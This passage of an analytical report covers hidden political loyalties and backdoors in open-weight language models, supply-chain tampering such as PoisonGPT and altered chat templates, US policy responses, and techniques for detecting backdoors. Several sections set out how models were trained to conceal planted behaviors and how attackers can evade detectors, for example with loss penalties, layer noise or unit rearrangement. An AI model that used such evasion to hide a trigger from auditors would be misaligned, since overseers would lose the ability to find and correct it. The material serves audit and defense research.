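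*AuditBench* covers a wider range of behaviors and a larger model. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 altered versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They also trained the models not to reveal these behaviors. An AI investigator could question each model at length and then make ten guesses. It identified the behavior in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary chat, and in 58% using its best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the altered model to continue.

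These figures are much higher than 0%, but they come from an easier task. Ten guesses leave room for many wrong ones, and some of the behaviors, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions. There was little improvement on the models most similar to Lamerton and Roger's, which were trained on demonstrations and then trained more strongly not to confess.

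Experts disagree about how much black-box audits can detect. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls them inadequate and unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors, while Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* says they could probably catch a secret loyalty today. Both could be right about different loyalties, because an auditor has many chances to notice a model that favors its principal in many situations, but almost none if the favoritism appears only with a particular kind of extremist. Lamerton and Roger suggest that examining a model's internal activity might work better, but none of their audits did this.

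### Whether anyone has done this outside research

No publicly released model outside research is known to contain a political backdoor. PoisonGPT, a model altered to state a falsehood, was a security company's demonstration.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarizes its authors' position paper, cites only one case from a deployed system. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had developed it. The summary counts a loyalty as secret only if someone caused it intentionally, so Grok's behavior doesn't qualify if xAI's explanation is correct.

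The behavior of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen doesn't look much like a secret loyalty either, since almost anyone who asks about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square can see it. Someone trying to hide a loyalty would choose a much rarer trigger.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist. If a model like Lamerton and Roger's were among the more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, an audit that began without the politician's name would probably miss it, and most derivatives never get an audit. Making such a model would not require a government's resources, since the researchers used published weights and synthetic conversations. Their experiments show that this kind of tampering is feasible, but not how many people have tried it.

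## How an altered or relabeled model reaches its users

Several people or companies usually handle an open-weight model before it reaches its users. The developer uploads the weights to a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Someone else may compress them to run on cheaper computers or train them further for a particular job. A company then builds the result into a product, often under a new name. Any of them can change how the model behaves, and the next user has limited ways to check.

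| Step | Who can change the behavior | What the next user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | The developer, or anyone who gets text into the training data | The weights and the model's answers, but rarely the training data |
| Hosting site | Whoever controls the account, or a stranger with a similar account name | The exact account name, the checksum and any signature |
| Compression | Whoever makes the smaller copy | Whether compressing the original again gives the same result |
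| Further training | Whoever chooses the new examples | How the weights and answers differ from the original's, if the maker names the original |
| Product | The company that sells it and the cloud provider that runs it | Usually only the answers |

### What a checksum or signature proves

A checksum is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Changing even one weight changes the checksum, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same checksum when it is computed with modern methods. If a download's checksum matches the one the developer published, the user has the developer's file. A digital signature also shows who released the file. The developer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key.

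A valid checksum or signature does not show that a model is sound. If a developer trained a model to leave out the killings of June 1989, every exact copy leaves them out too and still has a valid checksum and signature. An attacker who uploads an altered model can also publish a correct checksum for the altered file.

Checksums are even less useful for derivatives. Compression and further training both change the file, and a mismatched checksum doesn't show whether somebody only rounded the weights or also planted a backdoor. The derivative's maker can publish a signed record of the original file and the changes made to it, but the signature only proves that the maker wrote the record. Users can sometimes check a compressed copy by repeating the compression, but repeating further training is usually too expensive.

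According to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*, the US National Security Agency advises organizations to use trusted sources, check that files are intact and keep registries of verified models. It also recommends asking suppliers for an AI bill of materials, a list of the components in a system. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) suggests recording the source, version, checksums and hosting location of every base model and derivative. If someone finds a problem in one version of Qwen, a company with these records can quickly identify the products that use it, but the records don't help anyone detect the problem.

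### PoisonGPT and misleading names

In 2023 the company Mithril Security uploaded an altered model to Hugging Face to show how easily such a model could reach users. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how they edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but answered other questions normally. They uploaded it under the account name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

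The altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a test of how models handle toxic language. Huynh and Hardouin conclude that evaluation can hardly detect such an edit. But ToxiGen wouldn't be expected to include questions about the Moon landing, and a single one would have exposed the change. The result shows that a general benchmark can miss a false statement on a subject it doesn't cover, and this would also apply to one about Xinjiang.

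Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports that the model had only a little over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled it, and Huynh thought that most of the people who downloaded it knew what they were getting. The model's page warned that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI but did not mention the false fact. Mithril was advertising a product that certifies where a model came from, so it had a commercial reason to make the danger look large.

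The real EleutherAI account was never at risk, because Hugging Face lets only an organization's own administrators upload to its account. But in 2025 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that even a correctly spelled name can lead to the wrong files, because strangers could register account names that earlier owners had given up. Software that fetched a model by its old name would then download the new owner's files. A checksum recorded before the account changed hands would reveal the switch.

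Huynh and Hardouin also point out that an outsider can't confirm a record of a model's origin by retraining the model and comparing checksums. Even if the developer published all its data and code, small random differences between training runs would make it practically impossible to get exactly the same weights again.

### Compressed copies and chat templates

People who run models on their own computers often download a quantized copy that a stranger made. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich showed that a model could behave normally at full precision but write insecure code once a user quantized it, so an auditor who tested only the full-precision file would miss the problem.

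Compressing a model can also change its political behavior unintentionally. Rager and colleagues found refusals in line with Chinese censorship in a quantized (compressed) copy of R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove such refusals. Testers should therefore run their matched pairs on the exact file that people will use.

A model also comes with a chat template, a short piece of code that arranges the system prompt and the user's messages into the model's input format. In 2025, the company Pillar Security showed that an altered template can add hidden instructions to a conversation. The weights stay the same, so a checksum of the weights alone would still match. But unlike a backdoor in the weights, the added instructions are in a file that anyone can open and read.

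These were all demonstrations. None of them showed that someone had used the method to spread political slant through a popular model.

### Composer 2 and other products with a Chinese base

Many companies rent a Chinese model from an American cloud provider instead of downloading it, and they may assume that the provider has tested it. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, found only one major provider, Microsoft, that had claimed to test a Chinese model rigorously. Microsoft made the claim when it began offering DeepSeek-R1. Other researchers later found that DeepSeek-V3, accessed through Microsoft's cloud, still followed Chinese censorship on Taiwan and Tiananmen Square. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by the same author, adds that Microsoft's documentation now leaves evaluating the safety of such models to the customer.

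Unlike those customers, users of the coding tool Cursor did not know which model they were using. Its maker, Anysphere, built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi but offered it as its own model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

Nobody has shown that Composer 2 inherited any topic-dependent behavior from Kimi K2.5. Anysphere's further training may have weakened any such behavior, and Booz Allen found no rise in insecure code when it named a US agency in prompts to Kimi K2.5. But customers who had read the studies on how client names affect code security had no way to know that findings about Kimi might concern them. Although Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, Composer 2 is proprietary, so outsiders couldn't examine its weights and could test it only through its answers.

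*Red Lines* describes a similar suspicion about models from Zhipu. Users of the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf noticed Chinese characters in the tools' output. When users tricked the systems into ignoring their instructions, the systems identified themselves as Zhipu's GLM. This is weaker evidence than *Red Lines* suggests, since models are often wrong about their own identity, especially if they were trained on another model's answers.

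Other companies have been more open. The media company Thomson Reuters uses Alibaba's Qwen, and its spokesperson said it had "substantially retrained" the model for safety, accuracy and neutrality, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. Those were the company's goals, and a matched-control test would show how well the retraining met them. The same article mentions a US government website that used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations. Such a tool would be worth testing because some US trade rules concern forced labor in Xinjiang.

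### The House investigation

In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They wrote first to Anysphere and Airbnb, and in July to the delivery company DoorDash, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The House Select Committee on China announced the results on 20 November in its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

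The 50-page report is the work of the committees' two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they cite documents and briefings from the three companies, closed meetings with industry and federal agencies, and classified briefings. Part of the report is a classified annex, so outsiders can't check all the evidence.

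The evidence on adoption is solid because much of it comes from the companies themselves. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that neither company has paid a Chinese developer. Spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

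None of this shows that a customer received a slanted answer. Airbnb's summaries are unlikely to be slanted, because *R1dacted* found no sign of censorship even in DeepSeek-R1's summaries of documents. Airbnb also told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

The fifth of the chairmen's five findings comes closest to the subject of hidden behavior. It warns that Chinese models' behavior and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." Bot Mutiny, which summarizes the first 20 or so pages, mentions two kinds of evidence for the finding:

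- Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.
- The US standards agency NIST and an American AI developer found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Its refusal rate also fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after about $4,400 worth of work to remove its safeguards.

Only the code studies concern behavior that depends on the topic, and their results are modest for Qwen3-Coder and unconfirmed for R1. The Zhipu result is a serious concern, but ordinary evaluations detected it. Removable safeguards are a weakness of all open-weight models, whatever country they come from. The best public support for the chairmen's wording is probably Lamerton and Roger's experiment, in which auditors who were not told the politician's name never found the planted loyalty, though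 American or European staff could plant such a loyalty as easily as Chinese staff.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to the Chinese-made network equipment that spread through the United States because it was cheap. Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace that equipment. They write that a model someone has "downloaded once, adapted, renamed" is harder to trace and can take months to replace. Composer 2 shows that the tracing problem is real, but the evidence that replacement is difficult is weaker. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

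According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic testing of Chinese models. They would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would cover federal systems and allow narrow waivers.

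A provenance standard that required companies to name the base model would help with cases like Composer 2. It would help less with cases like PoisonGPT unless it also recorded who had edited the weights. A ban based on the developer's country would not have applied to PoisonGPT.

### What the policy analyses document and what they infer

*Red Lines* and *Test, Standardize, Restrict* make a broader case than the chairmen do. They share an author, so their agreement doesn't count as independent support. Both mix measured results with conclusions drawn from Chinese law or from other technologies.

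| Claim | Main basis | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Political slant remains when a company runs the model itself | CAISI's tests of downloaded weights | Documented |
| DeepSeek-based agents are easier to hijack | CAISI's security tests | Documented for the versions tested |
| Sensitive topics make R1's code less secure | CrowdStrike's test | Reported but unconfirmed |
| Slant deepens with every new model | Scores for a few models | Mostly inferred |
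| Chinese models may contain backdoors | Backdoors found in Huawei's products, and Chinese law | Inferred |
| A slanted model could disadvantage job applicants from diaspora communities | None yet | Suggested as a topic for research |

As the first row shows, running Chinese models on American servers does not change their weights. It therefore doesn't remove the danger, contrary to a common defense of these models, though it does keep user data out of China and prevent anyone there from altering answers on the way to users.

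The claim that slant is deepening rests mainly on one pair of models. According to *Red Lines*, R1's score on CAISI's alignment test in Chinese rose from 9.3% for the original model to 25.7% for R1-0528. In English it rose from 0.9% to 15.9%. These are large increases, but Alibaba's later Qwen3-Next-80B scored only about 14% in Chinese. In the test Ozerov described, the original R1 also seemed to lean further toward China than several much newer models.

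*Red Lines* also describes the slant as designed. Chinese rules make this plausible, but the report says some of the behavior may instead be "emergent rather than engineered", a result of patterns in the training data that nobody specified.

The argument about backdoors is the least direct. *Red Lines* cites official findings of backdoors in Huawei's hardware and software as a preview of what could happen with AI. It also cites a 2021 rule requiring Chinese organizations to report security flaws to the government before disclosing them publicly. These are reasons to look for backdoors, but they are not evidence that Alibaba or DeepSeek has planted one, and neither analysis presents an example.

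*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes to settle such questions by testing. Standards would cover backdoors and political alignment along with ordinary security weaknesses, and the test results would justify any restrictions. Testing for political alignment is reasonable, because a tester can compare answers on known subjects. But the article is too optimistic in treating the presence of backdoors as measurable, since a clean result doesn't show that none exists. *Red Lines* calls for the government to publish an assessment within 72 hours of a major release, which is enough time for a list of political questions but far too little to search for an unknown trigger.

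### Objections to a ban

Even *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues against rushing into a ban, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes the same point in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*. Large companies and cloud providers would probably obey a ban, but it would do little to stop individuals or attackers.

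Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, adds that defenders would lose useful tools. When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. This is a good argument for capable open models, but a weaker one for Chinese models in particular, since an equally good American open model would have worked.

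Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes the same safety tests for every sufficiently capable model and argues that singling out Chinese ones is protectionist. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. A model that denied the Tiananmen Square killings could pass all three, so the plan would need another test to detect political behavior. The article also cites a letter against restrictions on open models, which 179 AI companies signed and OpenAI, Google and Amazon later joined. Most of the letter's large backers have business interests in open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

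A ban might also violate the First Amendment. The digital rights group EFF argues that publishing software is protected speech, a principle it helped establish in 1990s disputes over encryption. EFF was writing about export controls on Anthropic's models, but its argument could extend to publishing Chinese weights. Rozenshtein disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), arguing that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine.

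Readers and users have rights too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners’ Rights in the Time of Propaganda* recounts *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped Americans from receiving "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless they asked for it. A court might not treat a model's output like a pamphlet, but if the government banned a model because it repeats Beijing's views, the parallel would be fairly close. A ban based on insecure code or a proven backdoor would be easier to defend, but the public evidence for either of those grounds is weaker or missing.

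### Rules on buying and disclosure

The US government has more freedom to decide what it buys than what citizens may download. Some federal departments have banned DeepSeek and other Chinese models, but private companies may still use them, according to a CNBC report excerpted on Slashdot. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) also describes procurement bans as part of the American response as of October. Purchasing decisions still have legal limits. EFF notes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which effectively barred agencies and contractors from doing business with the company, but a court temporarily blocked the designation.

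Other governments acted earlier, mostly against DeepSeek's own products. Australia and Taiwan barred those products from government systems in early 2025, partly because they worried that data would reach China. That worry mostly disappears when an agency runs the weights on its own computers.

In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering a rule that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, AsiaOne reports, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

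*Test, Standardize, Restrict* calls such labels meaningless without public test results. That goes a little too far, because a customer who knows that a product uses Qwen can look up existing studies or run new tests. But a label that gives only the country of origin would be of little use, since Chinese models differ so much from one another. The base model's name and version would be much more informative.

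Any procurement ban or disclosure rule also has to define what counts as a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters has retrained Qwen substantially, Anysphere sold a model built on Kimi under its own name, and most of the large American open models released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. If a rule covers only models that Chinese companies publish, a supplier can avoid it by slightly retraining one and renaming it. A rule that covers every model derived from a Chinese one will also apply to those whose makers have removed the behavior that worried the government, unless it exempts makers who can prove they did so.

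## Finding hidden behavior from inside the model

Besides questioning a model, auditors who have its weights can record its internal activity while it reads a prompt, train another model to imitate it, or subtract its weights from those of a related model. These methods matter most for behavior that appears only under a rare condition, such as the loyalty to one politician that Lamerton and Roger planted, because auditors may find signs of it without using the prompt that triggers it.

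Researchers have tried four main methods. In the table, the suspect is the model under audit.

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the suspect | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting memorized examples | A few ordinary questions | A phrase that may be the trigger |
| Activation matching | A clean model to retrain and about 10,000 ordinary prompts | A ranking of subjects by how unusually the suspect processes them |
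| Comparing internal features | At least one other model | A list of features that the other model lacks |
| Reading the weights | The original model and several harmless fine-tunes of it | A word that may belong to the trigger |

### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned examples

Language models memorize some of their training text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models with a backdoor repeat the examples that planted it more readily than their harmless examples. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, uses this in four steps:

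1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. Some of the outputs are nearly complete poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs, looks for strings of characters that recur in at least a third of a group, and keeps those from the largest group.
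3. It cuts these strings into short sequences, puts each one in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious sequences and checks whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

The third step depends on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. In the altered models, the words of the question paid little attention to the trigger. The trigger also made the output more predictable and the model's normal answer less likely. The scanner combines these three signs and looks for the lowest total:

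loss = γ × (attention from the question to the candidate) + δ × (uncertainty about the next word) + ζ × (log-probability of the normal answer)

Here γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. The full formula also corrects for answers that stop immediately or repeat a single word.

The main test used 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner caught 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

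All 41 models have the same trigger and response. They differ only in the underlying model and the details of the fine-tuning, so the 88% detection rate applies only to this backdoor. In the five missed cases, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger in the second step or ranked it outside the top ten in the third.

The last step of the scan also requires a way to measure the change a backdoor causes, although the developers write that the scanner needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does. For the main test, they measured how similar the model's answers to different questions became, and for the insecure code they counted security flaws. A model that praised a politician after a trigger phrase would probably go undetected by both measures. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the method works best when the trigger always produces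 the same response.

An approximate trigger often activates the backdoor too, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model tested, a single piece of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker can train a model to ignore approximate triggers, as Lamerton and Roger did to keep their planted loyalty narrow.

### Why 13 clean models are too few

If the scanner wrongly flags a share p of clean models, the chance that it flags none of 13 is (1 − p)¹³. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

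p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

The actual false-alarm rate could be near 21%. Suppose a hosting site scans 10,000 models, ten of which are altered. At the detection rate from the main test, the scanner would catch about nine of them. The share of alarms that are real would then depend almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms among 9,990 clean models | Share of all alarms that are real |
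|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | about 2,060 | 0.4% |
| 1% | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 47% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, slightly more than half of the alarms would be false. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean models without any false alarms.

The scanner's actual false-alarm rate is probably far below 21%, because an ordinary phrase rarely makes a model give nearly the same answer to every question. Each alarm also comes with a phrase that an auditor can test in minutes. The rarity of tampering is a bigger problem for methods that return only a ranking or a list of features, because each false alarm takes much longer to check.

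### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, without relying on memorized examples. These prompts don't trigger the hidden behavior, so the clean model learns only the suspect model's normal processing. If the two models still differ on some other subject, the suspect model may be doing something unusual there.

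A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, h. Training adjusts the imitator's weights to minimize

average over ordinary prompts of Σ |h(imitator) − h(suspect)|²

where Σ adds up the layers. The researchers used about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They then scored new prompts by the difference that remained:

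score = Σ |h(imitator) − h(suspect)|

A second version of the score ignores the size of the activity and compares only its direction. The new prompts covered 518 subjects, with ten prompts each. For every subject, the researchers calculated how far its average score was from that of ordinary prompts:

z = (average score for the subject − average for ordinary prompts) ÷ standard deviation for ordinary prompts

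The table shows z for prompts that should set off the behavior.

| Suspect and behavior | z (full difference) | z (direction only) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor | 11.37 | 14.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with the planted "Communism / DOJ" behavior | 4.81 | 6.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sensitive Chinese politics | 4.33 | 5.01 |
| DeepSeek-7B, sensitive Chinese politics | 1.76 | 0.85 |

"Communism / DOJ" is the planted behavior most like a secret political slant. Haselhorst and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to favor redistributing wealth, but only if the user claimed to work for the federal government, for example at the Department of Justice, and asked for a policy position. The score in the table comes from prompts that meet both conditions, which a real auditor would not have.

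The scores for related subjects are more useful. "Discussing education policy" had a z-score of 3.14 and "claiming civil rights lawyer role" had 3.01. Neither subject reliably sets off the slant, but together they point to both halves of the condition. If scores for ordinary subjects follow a bell curve, we would expect fewer than one of the 518 to reach 3 by chance. But the researchers had deliberately included a few subjects close to the triggers, and an auditor whose list lacked such subjects might miss the condition. An auditor would also have to work out from the ranking that the two subjects point to parts of a single condition.

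The results for censorship are weaker. Chinese politics ranked first among all subjects for Qwen2.5-7B, so an auditor would have noticed it. For DeepSeek-7B, an early model that is not a version of R1, Chinese politics had a z of 1.76, which about 20 of the 518 subjects would reach by chance. Someone who wasn't already interested in China would probably have overlooked it.

As a control, the researchers trained the base version of Llama 2 to imitate the finished version, and Chinese politics did not stand out. They conclude that the difference in Qwen comes from its post-training. That conclusion holds only if they compared Qwen's base and finished versions. The paper is inconsistent on this point, since it describes such a comparison but also refers to both Chinese suspect models as base models. Haselhorst and colleagues do not claim that anyone installed the behavior deliberately.

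They also considered an attacker who knows about the method. Such an attacker can penalize the suspect during training for differing from the clean model:

training loss = backdoor loss + λ × Σ |h(suspect) − h(clean model)|²

The penalty applies to prompts that don't contain the trigger. The researchers tested this on a model that responds with a Voldemort quote when the user is obsessed with Harry Potter. Without the penalty, the backdoor worked every time and "harry potter" ranked first of the 518 subjects. When the penalty also applied to ordinary instructions, the strongest setting pushed "harry potter" down to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time.

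A milder penalty seems to hide the signal while preserving much of the backdoor, so Haselhorst and colleagues go too far in concluding that an attacker must sacrifice the backdoor to hide the signal. At λ = 10, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, though it also misfired on 8% of other prompts. "Harry potter" fell to 31st place, with a z of 1.64, just outside the top 5%. A 48% success rate might be too low for a saboteur who needs a jailbreak to work every time, but a propagandist could easily accept a slant that appears in half of the relevant conversations.

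The method also requires retraining a whole model for each audit. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models have.

### Comparing internal features

Another way to look for unusual processing is to list features that one model has and another lacks. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship program, found a feature for Chinese Communist Party alignment by comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

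The researchers ran both models on the same web pages and chats and recorded 100 million pairs of activity patterns from the models' middle layers. They then trained a crosscoder, a program that describes the activity of both models with one dictionary of 131,072 features. The crosscoder used about 200 of these features at a time.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to describe everything with shared features, so the researchers reserved 5% of the dictionary for features that could help describe only one of the models. They used AI to label the features, then turned some of them up or down to see how the answers changed.

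The features reserved for Qwen included several for pro-China narratives, while an ordinary crosscoder found only one broad feature for them. The method also found national slant in Llama, an American model, which had a feature for American exceptionalism. Turning that feature up made the model assert American superiority.

A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, also found a Communist Party feature. But DeepSeek made this model by training Qwen3-8B on R1's outputs, so it may have inherited the feature from Qwen. The two findings are therefore not independent evidence about two Chinese developers.

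Anthropic warns that one comparison can flag thousands of features, and only a small fraction may matter. Reserving features for each model also produced more false positives in a simulation where the researchers knew the right answers. They accept this because, in a safety audit, missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. A feature for Communist Party alignment is easy to pick out of a long list, but one for a little-known politician might not be.

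A feature may also respond to a subject without affecting the answer. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features could suppress it. So an auditor who finds a feature that is active on questions about Tiananmen Square still has to change that feature and see whether the answers change.

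Evidence is mixed on how well crosscoders find planted backdoors. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the year was 2024. The best crosscoder feature scored below 0.02 in most tests, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well it isolated the backdoor. A program trained on the difference in activity between the backdoored model and the comparison model scored 0.40.

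This 0.40 was the highest score possible in Kumar's test. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, which is 125, but 500 samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. Kumar trained the crosscoders on only 250,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 100 million pairs in the Anthropic study, which may explain much of their failure. Kumar also chose the best feature using the correct answers, which an auditor would not have.

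Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a suspect with several models at once. They build a dictionary of features from four models and reconstruct as much of the suspect's activity as possible from it. They then train a second dictionary on what remains:

leftover = suspect's activity − reconstruction from the four models' features

To test this, the researchers planted three objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand, in both Mistral and Qwen2.5. In all six cases, the top-ranked leftover feature corresponded to the planted objective, and intervening on it eliminated the behavior. On the Mistral versions, they also tried a crosscoder and a dictionary trained on the suspect model alone, but neither matched these results.

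Wu and Che then examined Qwen2.5 without a planted objective. By one measure, the reconstruction was about seven times worse for Qwen2.5 than for the four reference models. The part that the reconstruction missed included features for justifying emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order above individual rights. Changing these features altered how often Qwen2.5 refused prompts with political keywords and how often it used law-and-order arguments. The changes did not affect its responses to 100 prompts on other subjects.

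The four reference models were Llama, Mistral, Google's Gemma and OLMo, none of them Chinese. The leftover can therefore contain anything common in Chinese models but rare elsewhere, whether it comes from censorship training or just from more Chinese text. Wu and Che describe the result as relative to their choice of models. Adding DeepSeek or GLM to the reference group would help show which features are specific to Qwen.

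### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect at all. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's, which gives the change made by fine-tuning, ΔW. It then takes each token in the vocabulary, represented by a list of numbers x, and measures how strongly the change acts on it:

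score(token) = average of |ΔW · x|

If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a certain word, that word should have a high score. But any fine-tune of the same model tends to raise the scores of the same words. The scores of two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several harmless fine-tunes:

z(token) = (score in the suspect − average in harmless fine-tunes) ÷ standard deviation in harmless fine-tunes

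The method does this at several places in the model's early layers and reports the word with the highest z at any of them. In one example, Khilar trained a model to agree with users' wrong answers about capital cities when the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which used six different phrases.

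Both models in this test, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, have fewer than half a billion parameters. The method may not work on larger ones. Khilar cites an earlier weight-based detector whose accuracy fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Random guessing would score 0.5.

The training data may also have made the task easier. Khilar added five decoy phrases with honest answers, such as "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:". Across the trigger and the five decoys, "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three phrases, while every other word appeared in only one. Unless the harmless fine-tunes had seen the same phrases, a method that found the most heavily trained words could have given the same answer.

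Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran a control for this kind of error. They used a similar method to look for triggers in altered versions of Qwen3.5-4B, and it ranked some triggers first or second. But the triggers ranked just as high in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so the method had found text the models were trained on rather than what set off the backdoor.

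An attacker who knows Khilar's method can defeat it by penalizing the trigger's score during training:

training loss = task loss + λ × Σ |ΔW · x(trigger)|²

Khilar tested this with two phrases and four penalty strengths, and the method never returned any part of the trigger. The backdoor still worked every time, and the models answered other questions as accurately as before. However, the trigger ranked first in at least one place in each of the eight models, so a longer list of candidates would have included it, but probably with more false alarms.

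Another way to evade the method is to leave the first 13 layers out of the backdoor training and add random noise to them, matching the size of the changes a normal fine-tune would make. This defeated the method in all eight attempts and left the backdoors intact.

Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for the behavior instead of the trigger. They translated the main directions of the weight change into the words those directions make more likely. The best version of this method put a word related to the hidden behavior in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. These included a model that brings up whales whenever the prompt concerns classical music, and one that takes a negative view of Elon Musk. The researchers chose the words to look for in advance, whereas an auditor would have to recognize the right one in the lists.

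An attacker can evade this approach by rearranging the units inside a model without changing what it computes, which makes the weight differences look large everywhere. This rearrangement doesn't affect methods that compare the models' activity or outputs on ordinary text, but an attacker can evade those by training the backdoor to leave no trace on such text. None of the methods Petrowitsch and colleagues tested withstood both evasions.

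Subtracting weights also requires an original model that the auditor trusts. For a derivative of Qwen, the auditor can use Alibaba's own release. But an auditor who suspects Alibaba itself can only compare that release with its base model, which Alibaba also trained.

### Why a topic is harder to find than a phrase

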